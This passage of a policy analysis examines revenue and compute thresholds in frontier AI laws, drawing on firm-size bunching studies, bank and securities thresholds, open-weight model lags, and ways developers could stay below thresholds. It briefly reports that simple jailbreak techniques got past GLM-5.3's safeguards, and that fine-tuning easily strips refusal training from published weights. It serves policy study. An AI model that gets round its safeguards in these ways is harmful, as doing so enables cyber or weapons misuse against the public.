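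Large developers can also gain from a law without lobbying for a low threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Leading companies spend less to comply with such laws than a newcomer would, but the states' revenue threshold removes most of this advantage by postponing the main duties until a company's revenue reaches it.

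### Why motive doesn't settle the question

The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions like the one that supported American laws banning Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether the Baptists were right about the harm from drinking.

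In the example with one large developer and five small ones, customers pay $30 million more a year after the rule takes effect. The six firms' compliance costs account for $12 million of this, and the other $18 million is extra profit for the large firm. The rule is worth having if it prevents $50 million of harm but not if it prevents only $5 million, whether the large firm wrote it to make that profit or to protect the public. The $18 million is still a good reason to look for a version that prevents as much harm without raising prices.

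A company's motive matters more when a legislature has to rely on what the company tells it. Anthropic knows far more than Congress about how dangerous its models are and what it costs to test them, and it has a stake in the answers. Motive matters for the same reason when investors warn that compliance would ruin startups but don't publish an estimate of its cost. Legislators can ask both for their figures and check whether a bill's definitions match its sponsors' descriptions of them.

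## How firms behave near a size threshold

In Kaplow's model, some firms stay small to escape a rule. Economists have looked for such firms by counting firms on each side of real thresholds, and they call an unusually high number just below a threshold "bunching". If many firms stay small, few remain just above the threshold, and the economy may have a "missing middle", with many small firms, a few large ones and little in between.

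Dharmapala and colleagues cite two examples. In 1989 Japan introduced a value-added tax that favored firms with sales below 500 million yen, and firms clustered just under that figure. In Italy, where dismissing workers becomes much harder for firms with more than 15 employees, firms close to that size grew more slowly.

### Working out a rule's cost from bunching

A company that stays small to avoid a rule reveals roughly what the rule would cost it, including costs it isn't billed for, such as managers' time. Columbia Business School points out, in an account of research on public companies, that a company will still cross the threshold if growth is worth more to it than the rule costs.

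Suppose that without any rule there would be 100 firms of each size from 40 to 60 employees. A rule with a fixed yearly cost then applies to firms with 50 or more employees. Afterward, 500 firms have exactly 49 employees and none have 50 to 53. The 400 extra firms at 49 must be the ones that would have had 50 to 53 employees. The largest of these would have had 53, so the yearly profit they give up by staying at 49 is about equal to the yearly cost of the rule.

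A firm slightly below its best size loses little, but the loss grows quickly as the gap widens. If a firm D employees short of its best size loses €500 × D² a year, the firm that gave up four employees loses €8,000 a year, which is the estimated cost of the rule. In general, if B extra firms bunch and there would normally be h firms of each size, then D = B/h and the rule costs about kD², where k is €500 in this example. Twice as much bunching implies four times the cost.

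The weak point is k, the cost of adjusting, because researchers can't observe it directly. *The Costs of Firm Growth*, which uses bunching to estimate a money cost, notes that more bunching indicates a heavier burden only if k stays the same. If firms can easily stay under a threshold by hiring contractors, k is small, and heavy bunching may be a response to a rule that would cost them little to follow.

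### France's 50-employee threshold

A French company with 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a special procedure for large layoffs. *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) uses company tax data for 1994 to 2000 and counts 9,916 cases of a firm with 49 employees but only 4,140 with 50. Firms with 49 employees were also unusually likely to stay the same size. About 34 percent had the same number of employees a year later, compared with 17 percent of firms with 40 employees.

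Gourio and Roys examined whether the duties cost money every year or mainly once, when managers learn the rules and set up the committees. If the cost is mostly sunk, a firm that has already been above the threshold and shrunk has less reason to avoid crossing it again. The data fit this. Firms with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by 2.4 to 1 overall, but by only 1.47 to 1 among firms that had once had more than 55. The researchers estimated a sunk cost of about one year's average salary, plus a permanent cost equivalent to a 0.04 percent payroll tax.

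Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a far larger cost, equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They estimated that the rules reduced French welfare by 3.4 percent of GDP. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages and didn't have to comply.

Their method depends on a regularity in company sizes. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of firms usually falls along a straight line as firm size increases. In the French data the line drops at 50 employees and then continues at the same slope. Garicano and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that every larger firm employs fewer people than it would without the rules. In their model, the share of firms left at each size above the affected region is

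T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

Here τ is 1 plus the tax rate, β is the slope of the line (about 1.8), and θ measures how quickly output rises with the workforce (they assume 0.8). A tax of 2.3 percent gives T = 1.023^(−4), or about 0.91, so there would be 9 percent fewer firms at each size. The estimated tax is sensitive to θ. The same data give a tax of 0.7 percent if θ is 0.9 and 5.9 percent if θ is 0.5.

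The two sets of estimates are much closer for a company at the threshold than for a large one. The table gives both in average salaries per year, and spreads Gourio and Roys's sunk cost over time at 10 percent a year. Garicano and colleagues' estimate includes a small negative fixed cost, which they suggest may reflect savings from better record-keeping.

| Employees | Gourio and Roys | Garicano and colleagues |
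|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 salaries | 0.21 salaries |
| 100 | 0.14 salaries | 1.36 salaries |
| 500 | 0.30 salaries | 10.6 salaries |

Gourio and Roys fitted their model to the firms closest to 50 employees, while Garicano and colleagues used the whole range of sizes. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the costs of firms far above the threshold, which can't be estimated from bunching. Gourio and Roys object that very small and very large firms don't fit the straight line well even in countries without such rules, so the drop may have other causes. Treating the cost as sunk explains less of the gap, because Gourio and Roys still estimated only 0.15 percent when they assumed that the whole cost was a yearly tax.

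Garicano and colleagues reply that a purely sunk cost wouldn't explain why even firms that had recently been above the threshold were unusually likely to stay at exactly 49 employees. That is a fair objection to a model with only a sunk cost, but Gourio and Roys's model also includes the small yearly tax.

Assumptions about wages explain much of the difference between estimates of the economic damage. If wages can fall freely, workers absorb most of the cost and keep their jobs. Garicano and colleagues assume that wages fall by only 70 percent of the necessary amount, so unemployment rises. With fully flexible wages, their estimate of the welfare loss drops from 3.4 to 1.3 percent of GDP. Compliance costs make up nearly all of that, and only 0.02 percent of GDP is lost because workers are in the wrong firms. Gourio and Roys find that removing the rules would raise output by 0.27 percent if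 the number of firms stayed the same. If new firms could enter freely, the gain after entry costs would be only 0.02 to 0.03 percent.

In their model, applying the French duties to firms of every size would reduce output by 2.5 percent and the number of firms by 7.9 percent. Moving the threshold to 75 employees would bring only about a fifth of the gain from abolishing the duties. The calculations leave out the duties' benefits to workers, but they suggest that a threshold can do much less economic damage than applying the same duties to every firm.

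### Firms that only reported being small

Much of the apparent bunching of French companies at 49 employees may be due to under-reporting. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recalculated company sizes from payroll records, which are hard to falsify because employers pay social security contributions on each worker. The spike at 49 disappeared in the recalculated data. The share of companies that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold.

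A company faced no tax penalty for misstating its number of employees in a tax return, but that number was often the only public information about its size. A union looking for companies without a works council would have relied on it. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 percent when the reported number passed 49. By underreporting, companies were avoiding the duties without limiting their growth.

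This weakens both cost estimates, because both used the reported numbers. Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data and got similar results, although the spike was smaller. Their estimate comes mainly from the lower number of large firms, so it can hold without a spike, but it would then depend even more on the assumption that firm sizes would otherwise follow a straight line.

In an official evaluation for the French government, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found no marked bunching of firms at 50 employees in payroll data. However, there were slightly more firms with between 30 and 50 employees than the expected straight-line size distribution would predict, and these firms grew slightly more slowly. Some owners may start holding back long before they reach the threshold. The researchers also looked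 for signs that companies were creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or using trainees to stay below 50, and found none.

The French experience suggests that a threshold works well only if the quantity it uses is measured reliably. An AI developer's revenue is usually audited, and misstating it can bring penalties under laws other than AI law. Training compute usually isn't audited, so a developer that reports less compute may not have done a smaller training run.

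### The $75 million threshold in securities law

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and errors in their accounts, and to have an outside auditor check them. Regulators repeatedly postponed these duties for companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

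The delay let Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compare companies that had to comply with similar ones that didn't. Companies that complied reported earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but the costs reduced the market value of small companies overall. According to Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley*, an early version of the paper found that audit fees had effectively doubled.

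More recent increases are smaller. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2025 that among 96 companies it examined, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption from the auditor's check. Fees then leveled off. The sample doesn't represent all companies, and the figure leaves out staff time.

In the early years, some companies took steps to keep their public float below $75 million. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, compared with similar companies. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, which could keep their share price down. Companies can also stay below the threshold by borrowing instead of issuing shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains that the threshold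 makes new shares relatively more expensive, because shares add to the public float and debt doesn't.

Estimates from bunching differ on how much this matters. In the working-paper version of *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) put the total cost of various disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median public company's market value. But bunching at the $75 million threshold was modest even after 2003 and almost vanished between 2010 and 2015. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to know what a company gives up to keep its float low (k in the earlier formula).

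A recurring cost also looks larger when its effect on market value is measured than when it is stated as a yearly bill. If a company with a float of $75 million paid an extra $219,000 every year, each payment would be 0.3 percent of its float. Discounted at 10 percent a year, all the future payments would be worth $2.19 million today, or 2.9 percent of the float.

The bunching faded even though Congress made the exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010, which should have made staying small more attractive. A likely explanation is that compliance had become cheaper, since regulators had simplified the audit standard in 2007 and auditors had gained experience. If AI audits also become cheaper, a threshold could distort growth much less after a few years than when the law first applies.

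Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs affected private companies' decisions to go public more than public companies' decisions to go private. The Cato Institute's summary suggests this is because some of the costs are sunk. But these costs explained only a small part of the decline in the number of American public companies.

### Banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set several thresholds based on a bank's total assets. Banks above $10 billion had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate losses in a recession, and lost some of their income from debit card fees. Banks above $50 billion faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and stress tests by the Federal Reserve, and had to plan for their own failure.

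Some banks limited their growth to stay below the threshold. New York Community Bancorp kept its average assets just under $50 billion for several years, partly by selling loans. It agreed in 2015 to buy Astoria Financial, which would have taken it well over the threshold, but the two banks abandoned the deal at the end of 2016. New York Community grew past $50 billion in 2018, the year Congress raised the threshold.

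Other banks crossed a threshold by merging. CIT had about $47 billion in assets before it bought OneWest Bank in 2015, and about $67 billion afterward. At the lower threshold, Chemical Financial had just over $9 billion when it merged with Talmer Bancorp in 2016 to form a bank with about $16 billion. A bank that crosses by merging can spread the new costs over many more assets than one that grows just past the threshold. These banks also had ordinary business reasons to merge, so the mergers don't show how much the thresholds mattered, but they illustrate how a rule meant to protect smaller firms can encourage them to combine.

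In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise the main asset threshold for stricter bank rules, which was then $50 billion. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and in 2019 it adopted a system of tiers that relaxed many of those rules.

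Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

In its April 2023 review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors failed to see how serious the problems were and acted too slowly on the ones they saw. According to Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, who led the review, the 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own changes made these failures worse by weakening the rules, making supervision more complex and encouraging a less assertive approach. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have fallen about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets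 in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023.

Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they caused the failure. Others who agree point out that supervisors already had the power to make SVB fix its interest-rate risk, and that stress tests at the time focused on recessions with falling rates. No ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose a quarter of its deposits in a day. SVB could also have met the old requirement by holding more government bonds, which would still have lost value if they were long-term.

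The rules averaged a bank's assets over four quarters and then gave a growing bank more time to comply. As a result, SVB's first full stress test by the Federal Reserve was not due until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion, and the bank failed before then. This delay is a stronger criticism of the rules than the change in threshold, because Barr's findings don't establish that the old threshold would have saved SVB.

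### Which features an AI law could copy

France has tried to make its thresholds easier to cross. Under a 2019 law, many duties begin only after a company has been above a threshold for five consecutive years, and a full year below it resets the count. The law also merged many thresholds into three, at 11, 50 and 250 employees. Mikayelyan and colleagues have found no effect in payroll data so far.

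Bunching in the tax returns did decline. For every 100 firms that reported 48 or 49 employees, 39 reported 50 or 51 in 2016, and 52 did in 2022. The reform may have made owners less anxious about reporting the true number. But the ratio was already rising before the new rules took effect in 2020, and the government had begun sending companies an official headcount in 2018.

The reset can also encourage firms to avoid the threshold. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, French deputies proposed shortening the period from five years to three, warning that companies would plan over several years to drop below the threshold before the count was complete. US securities law has a better arrangement, with a lower threshold for leaving than for entering. A company whose public float has passed $75 million generally has to fall below $60 million to regain its exemption by float alone.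 An AI law could keep a developer covered until its revenue fell below $400 million, so that dipping just under $500 million would not exempt it.

Averaging revenue over several years keeps one unusual year from bringing a company under the law, but it also delays coverage of growing companies. Suppose a law covered developers whose revenue averaged at least $500 million over the past three years. A developer growing 10 percent a year would be covered about 12 months later than under a test based on the latest year alone. A developer growing tenfold a year would be covered only about five months later, but its yearly revenue would be about $1.35 billion by then.

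The SVB case shows why a transition period suited to ordinary companies can fail for one that grows very fast. The French five-year wait would be much worse for AI, because at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, frontier training compute would increase more than 3,000-fold before the duties began. A few months to write a safety framework or hire an auditor would be reasonable, but a law shouldn't allow the same delay for testing a model that the developer is about to release.

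Several small increases in compliance costs should distort growth less than one large increase. Suppose compliance costs $3 million a year and each extra dollar of sales brings 50 cents of profit. With a single threshold at $500 million in sales, a company that would otherwise sell up to $506 million has a reason to stay below it, because giving up $6 million of sales costs $3 million in profit. If three thresholds each add $1 million in compliance costs instead, companies have a reason to hold back only when their sales would be within $2 million above a threshold. If companies are evenly spread by sales, the same number hold back, but each gives up a third as much in sales on average, so total lost sales fall by two-thirds.

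Dharmapala and colleagues make a similar case for gradual taxes, because lower rates just above the cutoff give firms less reason to shrink to that size. An AI law could require more as a firm grows, starting with reporting, then a safety framework and finally an audit, though each step has to be useful on its own. Splitting one audit into three smaller ones would mostly create more paperwork, and a safety test needed to prevent a catastrophe can't be reserved for the highest tier.

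### Whether a fast-growing developer would hold back

Slow-growing companies near a size threshold have more reason to stay below it. Gourio and Roys found that lower average growth made the French rules more damaging, because more firms remained near 50 employees. The average firm in their data grew its workforce by only about 0.8 percent a year.

The $3 million example shows how much growth matters. The table gives the time a company takes to grow from $500 million to $506 million in yearly revenue, the range in which holding back would be profitable.

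| Growth per year | Time in the range |
|---|---|
| 0.8 percent | About 18 months |
| 10 percent | About 6 weeks |
| Tenfold | About 2 days |

California's test uses revenue for a calendar year, so a developer close to $500 million could postpone a few sales until January. It would avoid the heavier duties for at most one year, since its revenue would soon be far above the threshold. It would also have to explain the slower growth to investors. If they valued the company at 20 times its revenue, giving up $6 million in sales to save $3 million could reduce its value by $120 million.

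A developer growing tenfold a year would therefore have almost no reason to keep its revenue below the states' threshold. Even if compliance cost $30 million a year, holding back would be worthwhile only for revenues up to $560 million, which the developer would pass 18 days after reaching the threshold. It would have more reason to hold back if the rule delayed its products. If it lost $200 million while waiting for approval, holding back could be worthwhile for revenues up to $900 million, which it would take three months to reach from the threshold.

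Fast growth does less to prevent bunching at a compute threshold, because a developer chooses the size of each training run. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by 5 percent to stay below a 10^26 threshold and still expand its sales.

New companies may be especially likely to plan to stay below a threshold. California's carbon market exempts plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. In *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, Oumarou (2024) found that plants bunched below that figure after the program began, but the bunching largely disappeared when he excluded new entrants. He suggests that changing technology would have been expensive for existing plants, whereas new plants could be designed to stay below the threshold.

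In Oumarou's data, the plants below the threshold produced about 1 percent of emissions, so exempting them left little pollution outside the program. He estimates that ending the exemption would raise productivity by only 0.2 percent. Exempting an AI developer that keeps its first large model just under a compute threshold could matter much more, because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its share of the industry's computing power.

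## Whether dangerous models will come from developers below the line

An exemption is safe only as long as exempt developers can't build dangerous models. The best evidence on whether they can comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them and some of the best come from companies that earn far less than the leading American developers. We can estimate roughly how soon a new danger could spread beyond a few large companies from how long these models take to match the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service.

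### How long the others take to catch up

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models had similar lags at release, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

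The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, which developers could prepare for. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that on another index only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher than Kimi in October.

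The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

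The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the model four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

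Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest documented case of a developer below one of the thresholds producing a model with a dangerous ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete software exploits without human help. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also built working exploits with GLM-5.3.

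Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models. That is about a fifth of the states' $500 million threshold. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and if it keeps doubling, it will pass $500 million in 2028. Because California's test uses the previous year's revenue, Z.ai could first qualify as a large developer there in 2029.

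But Z.ai is not a small company, since its shares were worth $65 billion in July 2026. The case is good evidence against judging developers by revenue alone, but much weaker evidence that a ten-person startup could build such a model.

### When a capability falls below a compute threshold

Z.ai may be below the American compute threshold too. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released in December 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GLM-5.3 would have needed more than 20 times as much compute to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

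If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a capability that first appears at C FLOP drops below a threshold of T FLOP after

log(C/T)/log(r) years

The table applies this to a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Below 10^26 FLOP after | Below 10^25 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
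| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The slowest rate is the middle of a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The tenfold rate is the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared models of similar ability directly and describes this method as quite unreliable. Its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold. The fastest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looked for the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, then averaged the results with subjective weights.

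The higher estimates are probably more relevant to an exemption, though they are less reliable. A developer catching up can use every method of saving compute, including learning from another company's model, so estimates that cover only pretraining algorithms leave out some of the savings.

According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below both the American and the European thresholds. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, about the same as xAI's Grok 4 (147), which came out less than seven months earlier and may have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of ability, so this comparison overstates the usual saving. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI marks the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

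Small developers may benefit less from better algorithms than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as models get larger. If later improvements work the same way, the compute needed will fall more slowly for a developer working at 10^25 FLOP than for one at the frontier.

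*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a threshold has to come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The FRONTIER Act would not allow officials to lower its compute threshold, although even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability first reached with 10^27 FLOP of training compute would be achievable below that threshold in just over two years.

### Ways to stay below a threshold

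A developer can also fall below a threshold because of how it builds, runs or pays for its model. Some would choose these methods to avoid the law, a form of regulatory arbitrage, but most of the methods also save money, so using them doesn't prove intent to evade.

There is no publicly documented case of a developer using one of them to escape a frontier AI law. This isn't very reassuring, because California's law has applied for less than a year and regulators have few ways to detect avoidance. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Europe, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a developer disclosed all its training runs.

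A company can build on another developer's trained model by fine-tuning it, reusing parts of it or enlarging it, and so avoid paying for most of the training. The law can address this by counting compute cumulatively, as the American texts do for fine-tuning, perhaps with an exception like Europe's one-third rule to spare companies like Corvid. But the most dangerous modification may be one of the cheapest. AISI reports that someone who has a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. It would make more sense to require the original developer to test the model without its safeguards before publishing the weights.

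In distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. A law can count the compute used to produce those outputs, as the European Act does, but the amount may be small. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters could generate a trillion tokens of training data with 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP. That is about 1 percent of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP it might have taken to train that model. If the law instead counted all of the better model's training compute, it would cover the distilled model, but also any small model whose developer had used a few thousand of the outputs.

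Recent disputes about distillation concern copying, not avoidance of safety laws. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a sympathetic Chinese commentary, describes accusations from Anthropic and action by three American security agencies. Moonshot says the gains in its earlier model, Kimi K3, came mainly from its own design work. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation. That is some evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend on copying, but nobody outside the company can check what it trained on.

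**Relying on computation after training.** *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, so it is increasingly practical to train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who run models on a very large scale. Ansari's *Beyond Training* examined 20 ways to monitor or control models while they run, and found that 15 could use technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a well-resourced government, and they are much less effective when people run models on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2025) found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

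**Dividing spending among companies.** The American texts add together the spending of companies under common control, so moving half its budget to a subsidiary doesn't lower a developer's total. They don't add together the spending of independent partners. If three companies, none of which controls another, each put $400 million into one model, they spend $1.2 billion together, but each is below a $1 billion threshold. A law could count everyone's spending on a jointly developed model, but it would then have to distinguish partners from investors, chip suppliers and customers who pay in advance, all of whom can influence what a developer builds.

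Developers can also divide their compute among several cloud companies. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar records. The software is less accurate when the work is split this way, and researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

**Moving or releasing abroad.** The EU AI Act covers any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its developer is based, so a company that wants European customers can't avoid it by moving its office. The rule works well for a company that sells access to a closed model, but badly for one that publishes its model's weights and has no business in Europe to lose.

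A capability trigger would directly address the first three methods, because it applies however a model gained its abilities, but it wouldn't help much with a developer beyond the law's reach.

### What a few months are worth

Defenders of threshold duties can reply that the most dangerous abilities still appear first at a few large companies. Computing power is one reason. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. By April, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models with higher cybersecurity scores than GLM-5.3. A rule that covers these companies will usually apply to a new dangerous ability before it spreads.

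The lag would exist without any law, but a law can require the first developer to look for the danger, warn people who can defend against it and limit access in the meantime. Anthropic did much of this voluntarily with Mythos Preview, which it gave first to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived.

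How much this time helps depends on how long defenders need to prepare. The table shows how much of the harm the lag prevents, compared with attackers having the capability from the start. It assumes that defenders start work when the first model appears, and that attackers do the same amount of harm in every month when they have the capability and the defenses aren't ready.

| Lag before attackers have the capability | Defense takes 3 months | Defense takes 12 months | Defense takes 5 years |
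|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| 6 months | 100% | 50% | 10% |

A few months are therefore valuable for fixing software, but much less so for replacing old hospital computers or building vaccine factories. Even a finished software fix can leave people exposed until they receive it. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied published fixes for the Firefox browser and built working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

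Biology is more worrying, because defenses take longer and a single attack could do enormous harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could have helped with either research or weapons. A safety rule that delayed help with making a working weapon by only four months would do little good, though these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could provide such help.

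The spread of cyber capabilities has so far done less damage than some people predicted. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls writing that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He thought an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities, he mostly stood by this view, though nervously. Lambert's evidence counts against the claim that catastrophe follows as soon as an open-weight model reaches this level of cyber capability, but a month or two is too short to rule out a rare catastrophe, and attacks may go unnoticed for longer than that.

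The argument about buying time also assumes that the law covers the first company. The state laws exempt rich laboratories with almost no sales from assessing the risk, so if the first company is one of these, the warning that makes the lag useful may never come. This strengthens the case for adding a spending test, but it is a weak reason to cover companies years behind the frontier.

### Open-weight developers abroad

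Extending the duties to every developer would not by itself make foreign developers obey them. Z.ai is based in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong. Based on its 2025 revenue, the highest fine it could face under the European Act is €15 million. European officials could threaten Z.ai's sales in Europe, but to collect a fine it refused to pay, they would need assets within their reach or help from a Chinese court.

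A government has more influence over the companies that distribute and run a model. If the developer is anonymous, these companies are the only ones a regulator can act against. A government could forbid local cloud companies to offer the model, require download sites to remove it, or tell banks and hospitals not to use it. These measures would reduce ordinary commercial use but do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy. AISI warns that once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them, share them and run them where nobody can monitor them.

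Governments may have a short time to act before a model's weights are published. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. Western governments could have used that time to test the model and warn software makers about what it could do, though they could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing it. AISI and CAISI already test Chinese models after release, so the public can get some of the information a safety report would provide even if the developer never writes one.

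Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that it is already too late to reserve these cyber capabilities for well-meaning users. He thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies recognized this in a June warning. If he is right, spending on defenses will help more than another reporting duty, at least for capabilities already available.

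Controls built into chips would reach foreign developers more directly, but probably not soon. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure their own use securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. In the table above, the compute needed for a capability found at 10^27 FLOP falls below 10^25 in about four years even at the slowest rate. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

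For now, a size-neutral duty would bind American open-weight developers much more tightly than Chinese ones. Delaying an American model that was three months behind a freely available Chinese one would prevent little harm, because attackers could use the Chinese model. Legislators could exempt open-weight models that are no more dangerous than those already available. But then the least careful foreign developer would in effect set the American standard, and officials would have to compare models on every kind of danger.

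The duty would be easiest to enforce against exempt companies in the United States. Alder, the invented startup with a model above 10^26 FLOP, has staff, bank accounts and investors that an American court can reach. If Alder sells access to a closed model, a regulator can order tests and require the company to withdraw the model if the results are bad. If Alder plans to publish the weights, the tests have to happen before release, because no later order can recall the copies.

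## Whether a more concentrated frontier is safer

Safety duties that drive out some leading developers, or stop new ones from joining them, also change how the others compete. In several economic models of AI races, developers take more care when there are fewer of them, because each has less reason to fear that a rival will finish first. Fewer developers are also easier to supervise, as Basu and Dixit's hamburger example showed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists their small number as one reason a regulator could approve each one. But the economic models leave out most of the dangers of a market with only one or two developers.

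### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

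Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety level just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader is therefore secure if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, and the highest safety level at which it still wins is

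s = Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e.

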